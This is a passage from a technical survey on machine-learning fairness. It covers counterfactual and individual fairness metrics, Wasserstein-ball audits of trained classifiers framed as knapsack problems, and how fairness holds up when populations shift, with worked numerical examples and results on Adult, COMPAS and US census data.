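A woman with the same education and income as this man is not his twin. Her unexplained parts are 1 and −1, so her distance from him is 2 when the two differences are added, and the classifier may treat her much better. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a counterfactual definition in which the counterpart differs only in the sensitive attribute, so she would be his counterpart. Choosing between the two definitions means deciding whether the man's extra education is a merit or an unfair advantage.

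For a linear causal model, a linear classifier with the log-loss and a type-1 ball, the robust objective reduces to

(1/N) Σᵢ max over v of ℓ(θ; v, yᵢ) + ρ ‖θ_U‖\*

Here v ranges over person i and that person's twins, and θ_U lists the total effect of each unexplained part on the score. Training thus uses the worst loss among each person and their twins, and adds a penalty on large weights. Suppose the score equals income. Gender has a total effect of 3 on the score, 1 directly and 2 through education, so a man scores 3 points more than his twin.

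The score I − 3G removes this difference and gives the man and his twin −2 each. But it uses the applicant's gender in every decision, which discrimination law may forbid. A classifier without access to gender could use I − 3E, which also gives both twins −2 but penalises education.

For non-linear models, Ehyaei and colleagues derive an approximation for small radii that replaces the weights with the slope of the loss. They also show that an analyst can estimate the causal model from data, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. The analyst still has to assume that each unexplained part adds to the effects of the known causes, and that no hidden factor, such as family wealth, influences both education and income. The method gives both twins the same label, although someone with different education and income might have had a different outcome.

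The experiments fitted linear causal models to Adult and COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and trained logistic regressions with 100 random seeds.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, causal | Twins treated differently, ordinary | Twins treated differently, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.79 | 0.73 | 2% | 0% |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.66 | 22% | 1% |
| Synthetic | 0.69 | 0.66 | 38% | 3% |

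The causal method's strongest result on real data is on COMPAS, where fairness improved greatly and accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Adversarial training without a causal model still treated 16% of people in COMPAS differently from their twins. The Adult dataset had little unfairness to remove. About 75% of people in it earn less than the threshold, so unless the preprocessing changed this share, predicting a low income for everybody would be more accurate than the causal method and equally fair.

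These tests use the same causal model for training and evaluation, so they cannot be used to check whether the twins are realistic. The Adult model, for instance, assumes that age has no effect on marital status. The comparison also omits training on twins with a radius of zero, which would show how much the ball contributes.

*Causal Fair Metric* (2023) learns the metric from data when the causal model is unknown. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) restricts the adversary to transport plans that preserve the causal equations.

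### Who chooses the metric

Every guarantee in this section depends on the metric, and most tasks have no agreed metric. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that the similarity of two people is an "essentially contested construct", and that papers on individual fairness often play this down.

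Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness without circularity, because deciding which features are relevant already depends on a judgement about what fairness requires. Some tasks also involve moral values with no common scale, which a single distance cannot represent. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several for reducing bias.

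One reply is to learn the metric from examples on which people mostly agree. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE. FACE takes groups of comparable items, such as names, finds the directions in which they vary most, and ignores those directions. EXPLORE takes pairs labelled comparable or not, and fits a metric under which the probability of "comparable" is 2/(1 + e^D), where D is the squared distance. This probability is 1 at D = 0, 0.54 at D = 1 and 0.09 at D = 3. EXPLORE is more robust than FACE to noisy judgements but makes poorer use of consistent groups.

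On Adult, SenSR with a metric from EXPLORE and without gender as an input had a balanced accuracy of 78.9% and a spouse consistency of 0.933, almost the same as with the original metric. With gender as an input, the figures rose to 79.4% and 0.966. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income class, and no human judged the pairs. Any unfairness in incomes therefore carries over to the metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes learning a metric from observed data, without further context, as an ill-posed problem.

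Other researchers ask people directly. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates a metric from a limited number of questions to a human arbiter assumed to be free of explicit bias. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts find it much easier to say who is equally deserving than to quantify similarity. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), 43 undergraduates each judged 50 pairs of COMPAS defendants. The pairs that a student wanted treated equally became constraints on training, so the method needed no metric.

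Averaging over many judges removes random disagreement but not a prejudice they share, as Fleisher points out. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to test a metric. Participants see two defendants who are similar under the metric but have very different risk scores. If they often consider the difference fair, the metric omits something they think relevant or includes something they think irrelevant. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) fits a separate metric for each community, from the judgements of ten annotators on 500 pairs of defendants. The communities don't have to agree, but someone must still decide which community's metric applies to a given defendant.

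### Individual fairness without demographic parity

An individually fair classifier can have a very large demographic parity gap. The following numbers fit an example from Dwork and colleagues, in which a lender's metric divides 1,000 people into two clusters by credit score. The distance between two people is almost 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not.

| | Low scores | High scores | Acceptance rate |
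|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (100 people) | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Majority (900 people) | 90 | 810 | 90% |

The classifier accepts everybody with a high score and nobody with a low one. Similar people get the same decision, so the classifier is individually fair, but the demographic parity gap is 0.8. A hostile lender could exploit this by driving away the whole low-score cluster with a bad offer, which would remove 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

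Dwork and colleagues prove that if no distance exceeds 1, the largest possible demographic parity gap of an individually fair classifier equals the type-1 Wasserstein distance between the two groups. In the example, 80% of the minority would have to move a distance of 1 to match the majority, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8. If the metric put the clusters only 0.1 apart, the gap could be at most 0.08. The choice of metric therefore also limits how unequal the groups' acceptance rates can be.

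Requiring both individual fairness and exact parity here would force the lender to accept both clusters at nearly the same rate, which would make the credit score useless. Dwork and colleagues propose keeping parity and applying the individual condition only within each group. The lender would then accept low-scoring minority members with probability 0.89, raising the minority's acceptance rate to 90%, and would still reject every low-scoring majority member.

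## Auditing trained classifiers and testing them on changed populations

The methods in the earlier sections build fairness or robustness into training, but a regulator usually has to judge a classifier that somebody else has already trained, using one set of test data. Taskesen and colleagues point out that the verdict may depend critically on which test data the regulator has. Their audit searches a type-1 Wasserstein ball around the test data for the distribution with the largest equal opportunity gap. Because the classifier stays fixed, the audit can use its actual decisions and needs no surrogate.

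### The audit as a knapsack problem

Suppose the auditor trusts the recorded groups and labels. The adversary can then widen the gap only by moving qualified people across the decision boundary, and it has a limited budget for doing so. This is a knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable selection of items. The items are qualified people, and the capacity is the radius ρ. Taskesen and colleagues prove that the largest gap in favour of group a is

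observed difference + max over z in [0, 1]ᴺ of { (1/N) Σ cᵢzᵢ : (1/N) Σ dᵢzᵢ ≤ ρ }

Here dᵢ is person i's distance from the boundary, and zᵢ is the fraction of that person's mass that the adversary moves. The value cᵢ is 1/p̂(a, 1) for rejected qualified members of group a, 1/p̂(a′, 1) for accepted qualified members of the other group a′, and zero for everyone else. Because the adversary can move fractions of people, its best strategy is to move them in descending order of cᵢ/dᵢ until the budget runs out. This is quick to compute even for a large test sample.

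For example, in a test sample of ten people, six of them qualified, the transport cost of moving one person across the boundary is a tenth of their distance from it.

| Group | Decision | Distance | Cost | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Accepted | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Accepted | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Rejected | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Accepted | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
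| 0 | Accepted | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The true positive rates are 0.75 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so the observed gap is 0.25 in favour of group 0. Let the radius be 0.03.

The adversary widens this gap by getting members of group 1 rejected. Moving the member nearest the decision boundary uses 0.02 of the budget and adds 0.25 to the gap. The remaining 0.01 is enough to move a fifth of the next member's probability mass, which adds 0.05 and brings the gap to 0.55.

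To favour group 1 instead, the adversary starts with the member of group 0 at distance 0.1, because moving that person shifts the difference most per unit of budget. The move uses 0.01 of the budget and shifts the difference by 0.5. The next best choice is the other member of group 0, ahead of the rejected member of group 1. The remaining 0.02 is enough to move a third of this second group 0 member's mass, which adds 0.167. The difference is then −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.167 = 0.417 in favour of group 1, and the audit reports the larger of the two gaps, 0.55.

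If the auditor doubts the recorded groups and labels, the audit can let these change too, counting each change as a fixed distance, and it becomes a linear program. With a distance of 0.5 for either change, the worst case in the example stays at 0.55, because moving features increases unfairness more per unit of the adversary's budget. If the distance for changing a recorded group is only 0.1, the worst case is 1. The adversary uses 0.01 of its budget to push the nearest member of group 0 across the boundary, and the other 0.02 to swap the recorded groups of group 0's second member and group 1's rejected member. The classifier then accepts every qualified person recorded in group 1 and nobody recorded in group 0.

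The distances dᵢ are hard to compute for complicated classifiers. For a linear classifier, the distance is the absolute score divided by ‖w‖\*. For other smooth classifiers, Ehyaei and colleagues search for the nearest boundary point with Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. They also offer a method that computes distances on a grid, but the grid's size grows exponentially with the number of features. If the search misses a nearer boundary point, dᵢ is too large and the audit understates the worst case. An auditor of a neural network should therefore start the search from several points.

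### Reading the result

An audit result means little without its radius. For the ten people, the largest gaps in the two directions are as follows, where a negative number means that group 1 is still behind.

| Radius | Largest gap in favour of group 0 | Largest gap in favour of group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.263 | −0.2 |
| 0.005 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.417 |
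| 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.11 | 0.85 | 1 |

Group 1 is at greater risk in balls of small radius, but in the largest ball the adversary can do more harm to group 0, which has only two qualified members.

Taskesen and colleagues also compute the smallest gap in the ball, so the audit gives a range. At a radius of 0.001, the gap is between 0.2 and 0.263. This range is narrow compared with the sampling error, since group 1's rate comes from four people and alone has a standard error of about 0.22. The range is a confidence interval only if the radius is large enough to account for sampling error. Otherwise, it describes how sensitive the decisions are to small changes in these particular people's data.

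An auditor can calculate how far the population must move before the gap exceeds a tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.5, that distance is 0.02 here. The auditor can then compare the distance with known changes in the features, which is easier than justifying a radius chosen in advance.

A small radius ρ can matter a lot when many people are close to the decision boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues analyse how fast the worst case grows with ρ. If there is an empty strip on both sides of the boundary, a type-1 ball adds an amount proportional to ρ. If people are spread right up to the boundary, the added amount grows like √ρ for a type-1 ball and like ρ^(2/3) for a type-2 ball. Suppose the qualified members of one group make up 20% of the population, and 5% of them lie in each band of width 0.1 on the accepted side. A type-1 radius of 0.001 then lowers their worst-case true positive rate by 0.07,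 and a radius of 0.01 lowers it by 0.22. If they make up only 5% of the population, the smaller radius lowers it by 0.14.

### Which criteria the audit covers

Ehyaei and colleagues extend the audit from equal opportunity to any criterion that compares acceptance rates between two sets of people defined by group and label, including demographic parity and equalized odds. With more than two groups, the auditor compares every pair. The method does not cover equal precision, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. Precision is conditioned on the decision, so its denominator is the number of people accepted in each group. Moving people across the decision boundary would change that number, and the method requires fixed denominators.

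For a ball of type p, the knapsack uses dᵢᵖ as the weight and ρᵖ as the budget. The worst-case gap for the ten people is 0.306 in a type-2 ball of radius 0.03. In a type-∞ ball of the same radius, it stays at 0.25 because nobody is within 0.03 of the boundary.

By the theorem behind the audit, if ρ exceeds α/√N, then with high probability the worst case computed from the sample is at least the true gap for every classifier of the chosen type. A companion result limits how pessimistic the audit can be, because it bounds the computed worst case by the worst case in a ball of radius ρ + α/√N around the true population.

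The number α is too large for the theorem to guide the choice of radius. It depends on the confidence level, the complexity of the classifier and a lower bound λ₀ for the dual multiplier. With 95% confidence and λ₀ = 10, α is about 60 even without the term for complexity, so a radius of 0.01 would require 36 million test records. The N^(−1/2) rate mentioned earlier comes from treating α as a constant, as the theorem does, but the bound on α in the proof contains a term that grows like 1/ρ. With this bound, the smallest radius with a guarantee shrinks only like N^(−1/4), though a sharper estimate might remove most of this difference.

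### Testing for exact fairness

Taskesen and colleagues sketch a statistical test that an auditor could use to check whether an observed gap could be due to chance. The test is based on the transport distance from the test data to the nearest distribution under which the classifier is exactly fair. For the ten people this distance is 0.005. Moving half the mass of the nearest member of group 0 across the boundary lowers that group's rate to 0.75, which equals the rate in group 1.

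A large distance is evidence of unfairness, so the natural null hypothesis is that the classifier is fair. The paper reverses the hypotheses, which looks like a mistake because a large distance would then count as evidence of fairness. It leaves the threshold to future research and suggests finding it by subsampling. In 2021 Taskesen and others published a complete test for the mean predicted probabilities of logistic regression, and Si and others published one for a wider range of group criteria. Both tests take the threshold from the distribution that the test statistic approaches in large samples.

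The form of the threshold follows from how much movement it takes to close a small gap. When people are spread evenly near the boundary, closing a gap twice as large means moving twice as many people, on average twice as far, so the total movement quadruples. In the example with 5% of the group per 0.1 of distance, closing a gap of 0.05 takes a total movement of 0.0005, and closing a gap of 0.025 takes a quarter of that. Chance gaps shrink like 1/√N, so the total movement shrinks like 1/N for a fair classifier but settles at a positive value for an unfair one.

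The distance therefore does not measure how unfair a classifier is. If the nearest member of group 0 were at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the distance to exact fairness would fall from 0.005 to 0.00005, while the observed gap would still be 0.25. No real classifier is likely to satisfy exact fairness, so with enough data the test will reject even a classifier with a negligible gap. With few qualified people in one group, the test will rarely reject anything, so a regulator should not treat a failure to reject as certifying that the classifier is fair.

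### How much fairness varies between samples

Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 subsamples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. In one version of the experiment they trained a new classifier on each subsample, and in the other they trained a single classifier and measured its fairness on each subsample. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all varied widely across subsamples, most noticeably on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit.

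They report the spread in plots, but a calculation gives its approximate size. Their subsamples contain equal numbers from both groups. For a fixed classifier that accepts half of each group of 500, the difference in acceptance rates has a standard deviation of 0.032. About one subsample in 20 will differ from the true gap by more than 0.062, and the most extreme of 10,000 will differ by about 0.12. Retraining adds further variation. A company that is allowed to choose its own test sample could hide a real gap of 0.1.

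A second experiment used 10,000 support vector machines trained on samples from HELOC. For each classifier, it compared the gap in the sample, the gap in the whole dataset, and the worst-case gap in a type-2 ball of radius 0.01. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the gap in the whole dataset, as the theorem predicts.

This is a weak test, because any sufficiently large ball would pass it. A useful audit must also avoid raising the figure much more than necessary. Suppose one group makes up a quarter of the population, and 5% of its members lie in each 0.1 of distance from the decision boundary. A type-2 ball of radius 0.01 can then change that group's rate by about 0.067. This is close to the 95% margin of 0.062, so at this density the radius would be about right for sampling error in 1,000 people but would allow for almost no additional change in the population.

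### Fairness transfer bounds

The evidence that the Wasserstein classifiers of Taskesen and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues perform well comes only from held-out records in the same datasets as the training data. Most evidence about how classifiers perform under real changes of place or time comes from studies of other methods.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from a fairness transfer bound, which limits the gap in a new population (the target) by the gap in the old one (the source):

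target gap ≤ source gap + change in group 0's mean prediction + change in group 1's mean prediction

The bound adds the absolute changes in both groups' acceptance rates to the original gap. If rates of 0.40 and 0.42 become 0.35 and 0.50, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.15, which equals the new gap. The bound is loose whenever both rates move in the same direction. If both fall by 0.1, for example, the bound is 0.22 although the gap is still 0.02.

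The bound is useful when the two changes are unknown but something else limits them, since anyone who knew them would also know the new rates. Suppose a model's predicted probability changes by at most L per unit of distance. A group's mean prediction then changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between its old and new features. For logistic regression, L is a quarter of ‖θ‖\*. If ‖θ‖\* = 1 and each group's features move by a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, each group's mean prediction changes by at most 0.05, so a source gap of 0.02 can grow to at most 0.12. This argument applies to mean probabilities, not to decisions.

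### Perturbing the weights instead of the data

Jiang and colleagues instead limit the two changes through the network's weights. They argue that a change in the data has the same effect on the average loss as some change in the weights. For each group, their method, robust fairness regularisation (RFR), looks for the small weight change that most raises the group's mean prediction. It adds the two increases to an ordinary demographic parity penalty. To a first approximation, each increase is the permitted size of the weight change times the gradient's length, so the method needs only one extra pass through the network per update.

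RFR takes less computation than searching for the worst data and works with any neural network. But the argument shows only that some weight change matches a given shift. That change might be much larger than the method allows, and then the penalty doesn't limit the new gap.

The RFR experiments use US census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other predicts whether they have a job. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, then the demographic parity gap in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

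| Task and change | Ordinary training | Parity penalty | Adversarial debiasing | RFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2016 to 2018 | 77.8; 3.26 | 77.7; 2.09 | 75.9; 2.41 | 77.5; 1.36 |
| Income, Michigan to California | 75.6; 5.22 | 75.5; 2.88 | 73.4; 1.04 | 74.6; 1.35 |
| Employment, 2016 to 2018 | 80.5; 1.07 | 80.4; 0.77 | 79.6; 1.17 | 80.4; 0.61 |
| Employment, Michigan to California | 79.0; 0.73 | 75.3; 0.42 | 77.6; 0.61 | 78.8; 0.44 |

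On income, RFR's gap was a third smaller than the parity penalty's over time and half as large between states, with accuracy less than one percentage point lower. These differences are several times the standard error. Jiang and colleagues write that RFR consistently outperforms the other methods, but adversarial debiasing had a smaller gap than RFR on income between Michigan and California, with accuracy 1.3 points lower. The employment results are weak evidence about fairness, since even ordinary training had a gap of about one point. RFR's main advantage on employment was that it kept the accuracy the parity penalty lost between the two states.

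Under the mildest artificial shift on Adult, RFR had a smaller gap than adversarial debiasing (0.44 points against 0.83). Under the strongest, its gap was larger (1.75 against 1.28), though it was about one point more accurate. The researchers attribute the decline to the first-order approximation, which holds only for small changes. None of the competing methods trains against an ambiguity set, so the study cannot show whether perturbing weights works better than perturbing data.

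### Trained in California, tested in 11 states

The census experiment with STABLE, the mixture of reweighted logistic regressions from Taturyan and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison. They trained income classifiers on 80,000 Californians, with race as the sensitive attribute, and tested them in 11 states where 68% to 95% of residents are White. They also built a version with the same components that minimises the worst-case loss over different group shares plus a fairness penalty, much like SA-DRO. Shifty, a competing method published in 2022, returns a classifier only if it passes a fairness check designed for changes in the population.

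Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap in the criterion that the method targeted, averaged over the 11 states and five runs.

| Method | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.751; 0.122 | 0.751; 0.081 |
| Fairness constraint | 0.760; 0.079 | 0.763; 0.036 |
| Post-processing | 0.753; 0.040 | 0.754; 0.057 |
| STABLE | 0.764; 0.052 | 0.765; 0.022 |
| Worst-case version | 0.758; 0.048 | 0.765; 0.022 |
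| Shifty | 0.651; 0.006 | 0.640; 0.003 |

The two methods that vary the group shares had gaps roughly a third to two fifths smaller than the ordinary constraint, with about the same accuracy. However, post-processing, an ordinary method, had the smallest parity gap apart from Shifty's. All the fair methods except Shifty were at least as accurate in the new states as the classifier with no fairness requirement.

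The constraint, STABLE, post-processing and Shifty all used a parity-gap tolerance of 0.01 in training, but only Shifty stayed within it in the new states. The average gap was eight times the tolerance for the constraint and five times for STABLE. Shifty's acceptance rate was up to 0.40 away from the target rate, and its accuracy was about ten percentage points below that of the other methods. It probably achieved its small gap by giving almost everybody the same prediction.

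ROAD and the method of Baharlouei and colleagues, both described in the section on reweighting, also did better than competing methods on census data from other years or states. Robust fair methods tend to beat ordinary ones on changed populations, but the improvement is moderate and they do not keep the gap near its training level.

### When the real change lies outside the set

The tolerance failed because STABLE protects only against changes in the groups' shares, which do not affect the demographic parity gap. Sampling error is small with 80,000 training records, so the gap's increase from about 0.01 to 0.052 in the 11-state data must come mainly from differences within the groups.

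If states differed only in racial composition, the slope of the overall acceptance rate against the White share would equal the parity gap. For post-processing, the gap is 0.040, but Taturyan and colleagues measured a slope of 0.217, about five times the gap. For the fairness constraint, the gap is 0.079 and the slope is 0.146. White and non-White Californians evidently differ from White and non-White residents of other states in ways that affect the predictions, and an ambiguity set that varies only the group shares does not include these differences.

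A guarantee doesn't apply to a population outside the ambiguity set, but the gap there may still be within the guaranteed bound. In the ten-person example, a recession might move everybody 0.15 towards rejection. The average movement would be five times the audit's radius of 0.03, so the new population would be outside the set. Among the qualified people, only the member of group 0 at distance 0.1 would get a different decision. The true positive rates would become 0.75 and 0.5, and the gap would be 0.25, well below the audit's bound of 0.55.

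The adversary in a type-1 ball concentrates the shift on the few people whose decisions most affect the gap, whereas a recession affects everybody. A type-1 ball needs a radius of 0.15 to contain the recession, and its worst-case gap is then 1, so the auditor learns nothing from it. A type-∞ ball of the same radius also contains the recession, but its worst-case gap is only 0.25. The type-∞ ball is clearly the better choice for a drift that affects everybody by a similar amount, but it gives no protection if a few people move a long way.

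Other changes break the bound. If the recession shifts only group 0, by 0.7, both of its qualified members lose their loans and the gap is 0.75. The ambiguity set covered this kind of change but was too small to include a shift of this size.

A larger radius cannot help if the ambiguity set excludes the kind of change that happens. Suppose a new support scheme makes two unqualified, rejected members of group 0 able to repay. The true positive rate in group 0 falls from 1 to 0.5, although nobody's features have changed. With trusted labels, no radius is large enough to include this population. If label changes instead add a finite amount to the distance, but the share of each group and label combination must stay fixed, the set still excludes this population because group 0 now has four qualified members instead of two.

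Before deployment, an auditor can only guess which of these changes will happen. Once applications from the new population arrive, it is better to measure fairness on them than to rely on the worst case over a ball of distributions. The auditor can compute demographic parity immediately if the applications include the sensitive attribute, because it requires no labels. Equal opportunity can't be computed until repayment outcomes are known, and the lender may never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Worst-case audits are therefore most useful for equal opportunity and equalized odds.

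### Tuning the radius in practice

The tuned radius depends on the selection rule, as the two COMPAS results of Taskesen and colleagues showed, and on the size of the training sample. Validation on the same population selects a radius that helps against sampling error. With 150 training records, that radius can be large. With 80,000, sampling error is small and robustness mostly reduces accuracy, so validation will select a radius near zero. The tuned classifier therefore has less protection against a changed population as the dataset grows, even though the difference between the training population and that of another state does not shrink.

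A radius tuned for training is also unsuitable for an audit. In training, the radius acts largely as a penalty on the weights, so the value that gives the best validation results may not match any plausible change in the applicants. An auditor should base the radius on the population, for instance on how far each group's features shifted between earlier years.

Taturyan and colleagues tuned their method on a changed population, using three validation states, separate from the 11 test states, to choose the range of group shares, which plays the role of the radius. They selected 5% to 95% for demographic parity and 15% to 85% for equal opportunity. The equal opportunity range almost certainly excludes the test states with the highest White shares, but STABLE still had a smaller equal opportunity gap than the ordinary constraint. So a range that works well in validation does not have to cover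 every population where the classifier will be used.

Validation on other places or years is the most convincing of these approaches, but its sample of populations is small. Each state had 30,000 validation records, which makes its fairness gap easy to estimate, but three states give only three examples of how a population can differ from California's. An analyst who wants protection against unusual changes would need more such examples, or would need to choose a larger radius than validation suggests.

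Published studies provide little evidence of how sensitive the results are. Jiang and colleagues vary the weight of the whole fairness penalty from 0 to 10 and find that accuracy falls slowly up to about 5 while the parity gap falls faster, but they do not report the effect of varying the permitted weight change. Ehyaei and colleagues show that the amount added by the ball goes to zero as the radius does, but they compare the worst case with the true gap at only one radius. The text gives this radius as 0.01, while the table of settings lists 0.001. If people are spread up to the boundary, that difference changes the amount added by a type-2 ball by a factor of almost five.
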